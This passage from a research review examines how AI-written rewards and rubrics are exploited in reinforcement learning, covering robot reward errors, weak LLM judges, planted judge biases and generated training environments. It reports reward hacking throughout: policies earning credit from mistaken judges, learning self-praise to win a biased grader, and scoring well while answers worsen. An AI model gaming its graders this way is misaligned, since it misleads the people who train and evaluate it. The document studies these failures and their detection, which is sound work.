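With the experts' ranges, the machine-written reward did about as well as the hand-written one (1.35 against 1.32 m/s). Most of the gain over the experts therefore came from the choice of physical conditions. GPT-4 could make that choice only with the ranges from step 1. When it had to guess the ranges, 15 of the 16 policies moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the robot's motor protection.

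The best of the 16 policies reached 1.83 m/s on the real track. Finding it required testing all 16 on the robot, because each had trained under different conditions, which made their simulated scores incomparable. The real trials thus served as F. The average of 1.66 m/s is a better estimate of what one attempt would produce.

In another task, a robot hand had to keep turning a cube for 20 seconds. DrEureka's policies turned the cube an average of 4.67 radians, against 3.24 for the policy from the human-designed setup. But they dropped it after about 16 seconds on average, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20. Average rotation alone would not have shown the drops.

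In the cube task, a simulator fault also sometimes produced extreme readings for the cube's angular speed. To limit their effect, Ma and colleagues asked for a speed of around 0.25 radians per second, and their F gives no extra credit above that speed. They say that the policy has no explicit reward for turning the cube faster, but the printed reward does increase with speed. When the measured speed ω exceeds 0.25, the speed term is 0.25 + 1 − exp(0.25 − ω). A reading of 3 radians per second gives about 1.19, nearly five times the credit for the requested speed. A policy could therefore earn extra reward by learning to trigger false readings. There is no evidence that one did, and the best policy turned the cube on the real hand at an average of about 0.47 radians per second.

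### Choosing rewards without F

In the thrown-package and dragging-gait cases, F existed but was incomplete. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* aims to win races while obeying the rules of motorsport and showing good sportsmanship, a goal that is hard to turn into a number at all. It replaces F with a combination of model and human judgement.

In each of four rounds, GPT-4o writes ten rewards, and five of them are used to train one driver each. GPT-4.1 then compares all ten pairs of these drivers, using video and data on the cars' movements, and a statistical model ranks the drivers from those comparisons. One of the researchers writes feedback on the top driver, and GPT-4o uses it in the next round.

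To decide which five rewards to train, the system checks how well each reward agrees with earlier preferences. It computes the reward's average value on stored segments of driving and counts how often the preferred segment gets the higher value. The trajectory alignment coefficient is

(2P − N)/N,

where N is the number of stored preferences and P is the number that the reward matches. A reward that matches 80 of 100 preferences scores (160 − 100)/100 = 0.6. Matching 50 gives 0, the same as guessing, and matching none gives −1.

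A later analysis in the paper found that it took about 100 stored preferences for the coefficient to predict which driver GPT-4.1 would prefer after training. The experiments collected ten per round, so the filter had none in the first round and 30 in the last, and it probably contributed little to the results. Like EvoNav's first stage, the filter is also limited because it tests rewards only on stored behaviour.

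GPT-4.1 agreed with people familiar with the game on 74% of comparisons, reasonably close to the 79% on which those people agreed with each other. With video alone, its agreement fell to 63%. Much of its accuracy therefore came from the movement data. RDA also provides numbers alongside images, but its numbers come from the reward under review. If that reward miscalculates hand contact, GPT-5 receives the wrong value as evidence.

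The researchers ran each version of the system ten times. They counted a final driver as valid if it spent no more time off the track or in contact with other cars than the worst of five GT Sophy agents. GT Sophy is a superhuman racing agent with a reward that experts refined over time.

| Version | Valid drivers | Better average placing than GT Sophy |
|---|---|---|
| Ten rewards per round, with human feedback | 10 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
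| One reward per round, with human feedback | 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Ten rewards per round, with feedback from a language model | 3 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

GPT-4.1 chose between drivers in both ten-reward versions, so the fall from ten valid drivers to three came from removing one person's written feedback on one driver per round. This is a large effect for little human work, although the person was one of the researchers and knew what to look for. Part of the reason may be that a pairwise comparison picks the better of two drivers even when both break the rules.

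The researchers also had to correct the evaluation, adding time spent off the track after they saw some agents gain an advantage through illegal shortcuts. Scores based on placing and collisions alone would have rewarded those shortcuts.

### When a model's verdict is the reward

A vision-language model's mistakes matter more when the policy trains directly on its judgments. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to fit a nut onto a peg. Qwen3-VL-8B, an openly available vision-language model, watched a video of each attempt and gave a reward of 1 if it judged the task complete. This reward rose during training, but true success stayed at zero in all five runs. The model often judged the task complete too early, for example when the arm had only picked up the nut, and training reinforced the behaviour that earned these false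 rewards.

Gumbsch and colleagues reduced such errors by rewriting the judge's instruction before training the policy. They started from three successful demonstrations and cut each one into clips that ended at different moments. In most clips the task was still unfinished. A second vision-language model looked at the judge's mistakes and proposed a new wording, which the system kept if it improved the score

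true negative rate + 0.01 × true positive rate.

The true negative rate is the share of unfinished clips that the judge rejects, and the true positive rate is the share of completed clips that it accepts. The small weight on the true positive rate reflects the view that false credit does more harm than missed credit.

On a can-moving task, the original instruction led the judge to accept 26.1% of unfinished clips and all completed ones, for a score of 0.739 + 0.01 = 0.749. After up to 100 rewrites, the judge accepted no unfinished clips and 68.8% of completed ones, for a score of about 1.007. An instruction that made the judge reject every clip would score almost as high, at 1.000, but would provide no reward to learn from. Gumbsch and colleagues noticed that the search could get stuck on such instructions, so they ran it ten times and kept the best result.

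The false-positive rate of zero applies only to clips from the same three demonstrations that guided the rewriting. Those clips show earlier stages of successful attempts, so none shows a policy that has learned to look successful. The training results are better evidence. The rewritten instructions raised success rates in several simulated tasks. When a real robot had to put a lid on a pot, its success rate after about 100 attempts was 20% higher than with the original instruction and similar to that with a manually defined success test.

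Some rewritten instructions worked because they matched the judge's visual errors. One called a blue stick red, which was apparently how the judge saw it. Such an instruction could stop working if the camera or lighting changed.

The nut experiment and the racing study used different models and tasks, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of training on a judge's verdicts rather than using them for selection. Still, the nut experiment was much more exposed to the judge's errors, because each false verdict directly changed the policy's later behaviour, whereas in the racing study GPT-4.1 chose among five finished drivers per round.

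### Sorting the failures

Dharna and colleagues distinguish two ways a system can surprise its designers. It can score well on a reward without doing the intended task, or it can break a constraint that the designers thought the environment enforced. Robot failures can combine the two. The dragging gait scored well on a reward, written by GPT-4, that omitted posture, and it also relied on simulated physics in which dragging was fast. Models also wrote the rewards in the racing study, where the game let cars leave the track. Lee and colleagues describe a failure with a human-written reward. They report in one place that it led the humanoid to kick the package, though elsewhere they say that it failed to complete the delivery.

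| Failure pattern | Clearest robot case | Source of the reward | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omitted requirement | The humanoid throws a package that it should push | Code written by GPT-5 | Strong: the robot passed the success test while violating the instruction |
| Grader error | The arm earns reward without fitting the nut | Verdicts from Qwen3-VL-8B | Strong for a model acting as judge |
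| Environment flaw | The dragging gait works only in simulation | Code written by GPT-4 | Moderate: the reward also lacked posture terms |
| Grader tampering | None | – | No well-documented case with a machine-written reward |
| Invalid task | None | – | No well-documented case with a machine-written reward |

The grader-error entry is the only one where the reward came directly from a model's verdicts instead of from code. Machine-written code contains comparable mistakes, such as the contact score that requires no contact and Eureka's reversed spin penalties, but there is no clear demonstration of a policy exploiting one of these mistakes at the expense of the task.

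The dragging gait is a mixed case, but the omitted requirement seems to have mattered more, because adding the safety instruction was enough to get the real robot walking, even without varying the simulator's physics.

The lack of grader tampering is unsurprising, because these policies output only joint movements or driving controls and cannot access the file that computes their reward. Invalid tasks are also unlikely in these studies, because people built the environments and success tests before the search began. That safeguard is missing when a language model also generates the robot's tasks.

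## How do AI-written rubrics become rewards, and how do models exploit them?

RDA used GPT-5's marks only to choose between rewards, whereas rubric-based training uses the marks as the reward. Developers use rubric-based training for open-ended questions, such as requests for medical advice, where no program can check the answer.

### Writing the rubric

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang et al., 2025) gave a language model a question and a reference answer and asked it for a rubric of 7 to 20 items. A judge should be able to mark each item separately, without looking anything up. The model also labeled each item as essential, important, optional or a pitfall (a mistake to avoid). GPT-4o wrote rubrics for about 20,000 medical questions, and o3-mini wrote them for about as many science questions.

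One of the medical questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg patient with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents but recommends about 150 for safety. The rubric has two essential items worth 5 points each, one for the formula and one for the dose of about 150. Items worth fewer points cover the working, the patient's data and the reason for a partial correction. The rubric takes its dose from the reference answer, so if 150 were wrong, training would reward the wrong dose.

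The pitfall items in the printed examples are worded inconsistently, so no single sign is right for all of them. Two of them have a weight of −1, but the one in the medical rubric describes a mistake, failing to mention the risks of overcorrection, while the one in a science rubric describes correct behaviour, that the answer "must not" make a certain assumption. For training with a weighted sum, Gunjal and colleagues replaced the numbers with one fixed value per label, including +0.9 for a pitfall. Taken literally, this correctly rewards the behaviour in the science item but also rewards the mistake in the medical one. Eureka's reversed spin penalties were a similar error, although a judge that reads English may work out what the writer meant, while a program follows the formula. There is no evidence that a policy exploited the reversed items.

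The judge can mark the items separately, after which a program computes the weighted average. Alternatively, it can read the whole rubric and give one rating from 1 to 10. The single rating worked better for Gunjal and colleagues, who suggest that fixed weights can be brittle. They tested the resulting policies on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with marking criteria written by physicians. On 1,000 held-out conversations, the scores were:

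| Basis for the judge's rating in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| The answer alone | 23.9% |
| Comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| AI-written rubric, without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| AI-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

AI-written rubrics worked about as well as physician-written ones, as long as the model writing them had a reference answer. However, GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the main evaluation, so a policy that had learned to exploit its biases would have scored well on both. The science policies provide better evidence because they also improved on multiple-choice questions, where style does not affect the score. On those questions, they scored up to 7% higher than policies trained on the judge's unaided rating.

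*RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer procedure. Several models each draft a rubric from the question, a sample answer and a list of principles for good criteria. A model then merges the drafts, removing duplicates and resolving conflicts. Finally, it compares two of the best available answers and adds criteria for what makes an answer exceptional. For example, "Is the code correct?" might become a question about edge cases and running time.

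The collection has about 110,000 rubrics, with more than 30 criteria on average for medical and writing questions. A policy trained on rubrics that one model wrote in a single pass scored 60.9 on HealthBench. Each step of the full procedure helped a little, and together they raised the score to 66.2. When Li and colleagues added criteria with negative weights, the score fell to 63.2. They attribute the fall to judges' low accuracy on negative criteria, and they trained with positive weights only.

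### From marks to a reward

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give a formula that covers both kinds of criterion:

R = [ Σ₊ wₖgₖ + Σ₋ |wₖ|(1 − gₖ) ] / Σ |wₖ|.

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k, and gₖ is 1 if the judge marks the criterion as true of the answer and 0 otherwise. The first sum covers criteria with positive weights and the second covers those with negative weights. An answer therefore gains points by including what the rubric rewards and avoiding what it penalises, and the result always lies between 0 and 1.

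Suppose a parent asks whether a child with a cold needs antibiotics, and the rubric gives 5 points for explaining that antibiotics don't work against colds, 3 for suggesting rest and fluids, and 2 for listing warning signs. It also has a weight of −4 for recommending aspirin, which can be dangerous for children. The absolute values of the weights add up to 14.

A short answer that gives only the explanation about antibiotics earns 5 points, plus 4 for not recommending aspirin, so it scores 9/14, or about 0.64. A long answer that covers all three positive points but also recommends aspirin earns 5 + 3 + 2 = 10 points and nothing for the last criterion, so it scores 10/14, or about 0.71.

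The long answer scores higher because its extra coverage earns 5 points and its dangerous advice loses only 4. Training samples several answers to the same question and reinforces the ones that score above the group's average, so it would push the model toward the longer answer. In a weighted sum, enough points for coverage can compensate for any error. DrEureka's safer walking reward avoided this by multiplying its terms.

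The negative weight in this example only illustrates the formula, as all the weights in the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues trained on are positive. Without the aspirin criterion, the short answer would score 5/10 and the long one 10/10, and the dangerous advice would not lower the score.

### What happens when the judge is wrong

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and science questions with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained one policy with GPT-4o-mini as a weak judge and another with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong judge, and kept the rest of the training the same. GPT-4o-mini is much cheaper, which is partly why developers use judges like it.

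A reference panel of three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, so any difference between its marks and the training judge's comes from the judges, not the rubrics. The panel had no influence on training.

On answers from the untrained model, the strong judge matched the panel's majority on 92.1% of criteria in both subjects. The weak judge matched it on 82.9% in medicine and 75.8% in science. Its mistakes mostly gave undeserved credit, which is the kind of mistake that training reinforces. In science, it wrongly gave credit on 19.8% of criteria and wrongly withheld it on 4.4%.

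Mahmoud and colleagues tracked this effect during training with a measure they call the exploitation rate. Every 25 steps, they listed the criteria that the judge credited but had not credited at the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members reject. If the newly credited criteria are worth 100 points and the panel unanimously rejects criteria worth 40 of those points, the rate is 40%.

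| Subject and training judge | Share of new credit that the panel rejected |
|---|---|
| Medicine, weak judge | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak judge | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong judge | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science, strong judge | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

According to the panel, most of what the medical policy seemed to be learning by the end of training with the weak judge was not in its answers. This is a cautious estimate because all three panel members had to agree. But the measure itself could account for part of the rise in the share of apparent gains that the panel rejected. Once a policy stops improving, real new successes become rare, so the judge's random mistakes make up more of the successes counted as new.

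Other measurements suggest that the decline was real. In medicine, the panel's reward for the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.246 to 0.379 by step 250, then fell to 0.360 by step 450, while the weak judge's reward kept rising. On HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded, the same policy rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 at step 450. By those figures it lost about a fifth of its gain, although Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 and stayed near that level.

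The policy trained with the weak judge was still better on both measures after training than before, but reward hacking in the second half of the run undid some of the progress from the first half. Larger policies had the same problem. With 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate in medicine again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

Across the four main runs, Mahmoud and colleagues collected 53,447 cases of wrongly credited criteria. GPT-5.4 described the fault in each one, and a smaller model sorted the descriptions into three kinds. The examples here are invented, for a question about travelling with insulin:

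- Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%). The criterion requires a temperature range and a warning against freezing. The answer gives only the range, and the judge marks the criterion as met.
- Credit for something unstated (34.6%). The criterion requires a reason for keeping insulin out of checked luggage. The answer says to keep it in hand luggage, and the judge fills in the reason.
- Credit for a loose match (29.4%). The criterion requires a medical cooling case, and the judge accepts a mention of packing carefully.

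The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the mix of mistake types was nearly the same for both and barely changed during training. The policy learned to write more answers that almost meet the criteria, and does not seem to have found a single trick. Stricter instructions may not help much, because the judge was already told to withhold credit unless an answer met every part of a criterion.

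### The self-internalization gap

Paying three frontier models to mark every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore devised a measure that needs only the policy and the rubrics, which they call the self-internalization gap. It compares the policy's usual behaviour with its behaviour when it can see the rubric:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions.
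2. Compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives those answers while the rubric is in view.
3. Compute the same average with the rubric removed, and subtract the value from step 2.

In symbols,

Δ = mean[ ℓ(answer | question) − ℓ(answer | question, rubric) ],

where ℓ is the log-probability per token. If ℓ averages −1.4 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.5. The gap moves toward zero as the policy comes to write, unprompted, the kind of answer that it would write with the criteria in front of it.

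In each of the four runs, the gap closely tracked the panel's reward, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. With the weak judge, the gap peaked partway through training, near the peak of the panel's reward, while the weak judge's own reward kept rising almost to the end. A developer could therefore use the gap to decide when to stop training, though the benefit was modest. In medicine with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel reward across all three policy sizes, compared with 0.45% to 1.81% for stopping at the peak of the weak judge's reward.

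In one check on this method, the panel gave the untrained model about 0.75 on medical questions when the rubric was in the model's prompt and 0.25 when it wasn't. Training with the weak judge never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38. Part of the gap arises because a rubric contains many of the facts the answer needs, but the gap also suggests that much of what the policy has to learn is which criteria to expect.

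For the same reason, the gap can't show that a rubric has left something out, because its ideal is an answer that follows the rubric. With the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end of training, and by then the medical policy's answers had become worse in ways the rubrics hardly measured.

### Better rubric scores and worse answers

Mahmoud and colleagues had the same three panel members compare the medical policy trained with the strong judge against the original model, with and without the rubrics. The panel members preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't.

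The judges also rated both models from 1 to 7 without seeing the rubrics:

| Quality | Original model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

Average length rose from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. A more accurate judge reduced the loss of quality but didn't eliminate it. In a comparison of all four runs, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points with the weak judge and 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively. Even the best of the four trained policies, trained on science with the strong judge, beat the original model in only 37.6% of comparisons made without a rubric.

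The rubric-free comparison has its own bias, because its instructions required judges to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also based the accuracy rating on the number of false claims, regardless of the number of true ones. The trained policy made more false claims, largely because it made more claims overall. The proportion of false claims hardly changed as its answers met more of the criteria that require something to be included (a correlation of −0.008). A reader who values coverage might therefore rate the trained policy higher than these judges did. Its losses in conciseness and relevance are harder to attribute to the instructions.

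Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to the balance between two kinds of criteria. Presence criteria give credit for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, while absence criteria give credit for avoiding something, such as a false statement or an invented source. They had a language model classify 12,956 rubric items from 500 prompts. Presence criteria held 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified.

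During training, the share of presence criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With the criteria's weights applied, the gain on presence criteria added about 13 points out of 100 to the rubric score. If the policy had gone on to fail every absence criterion, it would have lost only about 4 points. The largest single gain was on safety disclaimers, from 25.6% to 60.4%, yet the judges' rating for safety fell slightly.

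Physicians wrote HealthBench's rubrics, and presence criteria still hold 76.1% of the weight and absence criteria 22.5%, so AI authorship is not the whole cause. It's easier to list what a good answer contains than every way it could be misleading or bloated. HealthBench is independent of the training rubrics, but it also favors presence criteria, which helps explain why the policy trained with the strong judge improved on HealthBench while judges without a rubric preferred the original model.

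Developers have also removed penalties on purpose, as Li and colleagues did. Gunjal and colleagues found that scores were 37.2% with or without the pitfall items. They suspect that models have difficulty predicting the mistakes another model will make. However, both tests used HealthBench, where three quarters of the weight rewards what a response includes, so penalties may matter more than these results suggest. If judges mark negative criteria badly, adding more of them would cover a requirement the rubric had omitted but would also increase grader error.

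Shan and Shao describe rubric exploitation as overfitting. A rubric is one of many possible estimates of what a good answer to a question requires, and a policy trained hard enough on it will learn the peculiarities of that estimate.

This explanation fits the medical results, but the evidence for it is correlational. Answers that met more presence criteria were also longer (r = 0.53), while meeting absence criteria had no relationship with length. Mahmoud and colleagues did not test the explanation directly by retraining a policy on rebalanced rubrics. They also had only one training run for each combination of subject and judge, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The panel can also be wrong. On a separate set of prompts, its members matched pass-or-fail marks from medical and science experts with a macro-F1 score of about 80 out of 100. No human experts compared the trained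 and original models.

### Judges with planted biases

A real judge has many biases at once, and nobody knows when a policy starts to exploit any one of them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided this difficulty by adding a bias themselves. Their test environment, CHERRL, uses the reward

biased score = clean score + 0.5b.

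The clean score comes from an ordinary rubric judge. A second judge sets b to 1 if the answer has a chosen feature and to 0 otherwise. The features were particular words, a particular format, phrases of blessing, and praise for the answer itself. The bonus is large, considering that Wang and colleagues count a clean score above 0.5 as completing the task.

They trained Qwen3-4B, a small model, with each of the four biases on two kinds of task, following instructions and answering health questions. Hacking appeared in six of the eight runs. They dated the start of hacking to the step where the biased score had diverged from the clean one and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

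| Task | Planted preference | Odds ratio early in training | Onset of hacking (step) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Blessing phrases | 1.02 | 68 |

The odds ratio, calculated over the first 60 steps, before any hacking, is the odds that a successful answer has the feature divided by the odds that an unsuccessful one does. A ratio above 1 means that the feature occurs more often in successful answers. Within each task, the higher the ratio, the sooner hacking began. Wang and colleagues infer that a policy finds a shortcut faster when ordinary learning already favours the same behaviour. With only three runs per task, this evidence is suggestive at best. How often the feature occurs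 initially must also matter, and Wang and colleagues think its rarity explains the two runs without hacking.

Once hacking began, how fast it spread depended on how easily the model could produce the feature. When told to use the required format, Qwen3-4B did so in 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for each of the other features. Exploitation also spread much more slowly in the format run than in the others.

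Some planted biases only reduced the benefit of training, while others made the model worse than it was before training. On HealthBench, the original model scored 42.8, and training without a planted bias raised this to 47.4. Training with the bias toward particular words gave 44.4, and training with the self-praise bias gave 36.1. On a test of instruction-following, all three hacked policies did worse than the original model.

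Wang and colleagues also built an agent that searches training logs for the onset of hacking. It has access to the prompts, rubrics, answers and overall scores, but not the clean scores or the nature of the bias. Its best version's estimates were off from the reference onset by an average of 20 steps over the six runs. Simpler monitors that judged each step separately failed to detect hacking in three of the six runs. A single answer that opens with self-praise may look harmless, but comparing early answers with late ones makes the pattern clear.

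These results come from one small policy, with one obvious bias at a time. The clean score also comes from a language model, which has unknown biases of its own. CHERRL is better evidence about how a known bias spreads through training than about how often real judges have such biases.

### Errors among the best answers

As a policy improves, it produces more good answers, so the grader increasingly has to choose between them. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, argue that mistakes at this end of the scale do most of the damage. Their argument starts from a standard result about training that maximises a reward r while penalising departure from the original model π₀. The best policy is

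π(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(r(y)/β),

where y is an answer and a smaller β allows a larger departure. With β = 0.2, the factor for an answer that scores 1.0 is exp(2.5), or about 12 times the factor for one that scores 0.5. With β = 0.1 it is about 148 times. Answers with middling scores soon become rare, so mistakes in ranking them matter little. An inferior answer that wrongly receives a top score becomes common.

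Zhang and colleagues calculated how ranking errors in the reward affect results in an idealised case where true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the reward reverses the order of the best answers and ranks the rest correctly, results look acceptable at first and then collapse as the policy moves away from the original model. If the reward ranks only the top 10% correctly, results soon come close to the best possible.

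Real rubrics seem to be weakest at comparing strong answers. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics from the prompts alone, then compared the rubric scores for pairs of answers with GPT-4.1's direct preferences. The preferred answer scored higher in 66.2% of pairs from a weak model but only 40.3% of pairs from a stronger one. Ties counted as errors, and two good answers will often meet all the same criteria, so the lower figure doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than guessing.

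To break such ties, Zhang and colleagues showed GPT-4.1 the two highest-scoring answers, asked what distinguished them, and added the difference to the rubric. In one medical case, the new criterion required the answer to mention urgent imaging. Four rounds of this, with answers from a varied set of strong models, raised agreement on the stronger pairs to 47.9%. A policy trained on the refined medical rubrics beat a fixed opponent in 34.4% of comparisons, up from 21.7%. In longer runs, policies trained on the initial rubrics peaked early and declined quickly, while the refined rubrics delayed the decline. The last stage of RubricHub works in much the same way as this refinement.

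GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged these comparisons, so another evaluator might find a smaller improvement. The HealthBench score rose too, from 0.300 to 0.351, but HealthBench also emphasizes what an answer includes, as does the imaging criterion. In medicine, the most common type of refinement (16.7%) required the answer to state something explicitly, while 6.6% of refinements added penalties or prohibitions. Refinement may therefore help a rubric tell good answers apart without correcting its preference for long ones.

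### The robot counterparts

None of these experiments included a robot, so each match in the table is an inference from separate studies.

| Failure with a rubric | Nearest robot case | Strength of the match |
|---|---|---|
| Grader error: a weak judge credits answers that nearly meet a criterion | A vision-language model accepts a nut that the arm has only picked up | Close: both policies trained on a model's verdicts, and reward rose without matching success |
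| Omitted requirement: the rubric gives little weight to accuracy and brevity | The humanoid throws a package that it should push | Close in structure, though the robot broke an explicit instruction |
| Planted bias: the judge gives a bonus for certain words | DrEureka's reward gives extra credit for false readings of a cube's speed | Loose: there is no evidence that the robot exploited it |
| Errors at the top: the rubric cannot separate the best answers | EvoNav's first stage scores rewards on stored paths only | Loose: both graders may fail on behaviour that appears only after training |

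The robot's grader made the more severe error. It gave a single yes-or-no verdict, which could be entirely wrong, so the arm never fitted the nut. A rubric has many criteria, and even the weak judge marked most of them correctly, so the language model still improved for a while.

Omitted requirements may be harder to fix in rubrics for language models than in reward code for robots. Once a person had asked for a certain torso height, DrEureka's reward code could measure it exactly. A rubric writer can just as easily add "contains no false claims", but a judge then has to find the false claims, which is much harder than measuring height.

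A language model can earn credit by describing its own answer as excellent, because its judge reads that description as part of the answer. The robot cases with reward code have no equivalent, since a robot's motor commands can affect what the code measures but can't include claims about how well the robot did.

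## What goes wrong when language models build environments and set their own tasks?

Rubric training starts from existing questions. When a language model also writes the questions, or builds a simulated world with tasks inside it, the tasks themselves may be invalid. Robot researchers have faced this problem since 2023, when they began using language models to design simulator scenes as well as rewards.

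### Generated tasks for robots

*RoboGen* (Wang, Xian and colleagues, 2023) describes a system in which GPT-4 proposes a task, plans the scene and chooses how to train the robot. GPT-4 starts with a robot and a household object drawn at random from a fixed list. Given a microwave with a hinged door and a timer knob, it might propose heating a bowl of soup. The robot arm would have to put the bowl inside, close the door and set the timer. GPT-4 also lists other objects for the scene, and the system searches for matching 3D models in a database of more than 800,000.

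Such a task is possible only if the objects have the right sizes and starting positions. A book has to be smaller than the drawer it goes into, a window the robot must close has to start open, and a document it must take out of a safe has to start inside. The system instructs GPT-4 to arrange all of this. A second model, which can interpret images, inspects the ten best database matches for each object and rejects unsuitable ones. Most of these safeguards depend on GPT-4 correctly judging sizes and positions in a scene it can't see.

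GPT-4 then divides the task into subtasks and picks a training method for each. If it picks reinforcement learning for a task with rigid objects, it also writes the reward code. The system trains each subtask eight times and starts the next subtask from the end state with the highest reward. Eureka would have selected with a separate fitness function, F, but this system uses the reward, so a bad reward can make the rest of the task impossible. If the reward for opening the microwave is mostly for touching the door, the highest-scoring run may leave the door shut, and the robot then can't put the soup inside.

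Other robot researchers have used language models to help decide what is worth learning. *OMNI-EPIC* (2024) combines environments written as code with a model of what people find interesting, and *Eurekaverse* (2024) uses a language model to generate a curriculum of environments. But an interesting task can still be impossible. A failed training run doesn't prove that it is, because the reward may have been bad or the robot may have needed more practice.

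### Puzzles with their own verifiers

Reasoning puzzles are easier to check than robot scenes because a program can often work out the answer. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used this to build training environments for language models. Given a keyword such as "shortest paths", Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a Python program with three parts: a generator that creates random puzzles at a chosen difficulty, a template that turns each puzzle into a question, and a verifier that marks the answers.

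One of these environments asks for the route through a grid of numbers with the smallest sum, going from the top left to the bottom right and moving only right or down. A printed example has the rows 2 7 3 1, 5 1 8 4, 3 6 2 9 and 1 4 7 2. The best route goes down the left edge and along the bottom, for a sum of 24. Routes through the 1 in the second row look attractive but add up to at least 25. The verifier computes the answer with a standard algorithm, so Claude never has to solve the puzzle.

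Claude also screened the environments it wrote. Each had to meet at least one of two conditions: the verifier could check an answer without a stored solution, or a program could efficiently solve a puzzle that a person would struggle to solve by hand. Claude then looked for unclear questions and loopholes, and had one chance to revise an environment that failed.

In the last stage, Claude attempted puzzles at five levels of difficulty. He and colleagues kept an environment only if the success rate fell significantly as the difficulty rose, which removed trivial and impossible puzzles. Of roughly 800 environments, 418 passed every stage. Some of the discarded environments were valid but too easy, so the share that was invalid must have been lower than the share discarded.

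A faulty verifier could still pass the last test. Suppose it miscalculates the cost whenever a grid has two equally good routes, which happens more often in larger grids. Claude's success rate would then fall with difficulty, as the test requires, but partly because the verifier made more mistakes.

He and colleagues tested whether code made the rewards better. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with three kinds of reward and measured its accuracy on two reasoning benchmarks, BIG-Bench Hard and the more difficult BIG-Bench Extra Hard:

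| Source of the reward | BIG-Bench Hard | Extra Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 65.9% | 11.2% |
| Verifier written by Claude | 75.2% | 14.6% |
| Reference answer computed by Claude's code | 74.9% | 14.2% |
| Reference answer from Claude's own reasoning | 68.8% | 14.3% |

The hypothesis was that checking an answer is easier than producing one, so machine-written verifiers should be more reliable than machine-written answers. The results support a narrower conclusion. Running code raised the score on the first benchmark by about six points, but the verifier did barely better than a stored answer computed by code. On the second benchmark, the three methods scored nearly the same, and none did much better than the 13.1% from always giving each task's most common answer. The comparison also doesn't show how many rewards were wrong under each method, only their combined effect on training.

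The number of different environments also seems to matter. With the total number of puzzles held at about 16,000, training on 400 environments gave 75.2% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 69.9% for 100 environments and 71.2% for 25. The trend isn't smooth, but it helps explain why developers want to generate environments automatically.

### Environments engineered by hand

In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2026) built 400 environments by hand, a slower approach. Many of the designs guarantee that each problem has a solution. To make an integration problem, the generator differentiates a function and gives the model the derivative to integrate. To make a Sudoku, it fills in a complete grid and then hides some of the cells. The verifier only checks the answer, and for Sudoku it accepts any grid that obeys the rules.

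Each environment adapts its difficulty to the policy. Training begins at level 0, and the top level rises by one whenever the policy gets at least 90% of a large enough sample right at that level. The easiest levels drop out as the range moves up. This rule depends on accurate reference answers. If 15% of them were wrong at one level, a policy that solved every problem correctly would score only 85%, and the difficulty would stop rising.

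Zeng and colleagues took a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model that had stopped improving much on its original data and trained it further in their environments. This raised its average score on six benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. More training on the original data raised it by only 0.49 points, with over three times as much compute. RLVE and ReSyn used different models and mostly different benchmarks, so their results don't show whether people or language models write better environments.

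### Websites where half the tasks are impossible

When a language model builds a website, all the parts have to agree with one another. *Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often they do. A language model generated 500 small websites for fields such as shopping, banking and healthcare, including their pages, links and database records. It also wrote 6,842 tasks and a test of completion for each. For each task, a search program then looked for a sequence of actions, up to a maximum length, that would pass the test. It found one for only 48.6% of the tasks.

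One task was to buy a wireless mouse for under $30 and place the order. The pages looked plausible, but four separate faults stood in the way:

- The shopping cart page was missing.
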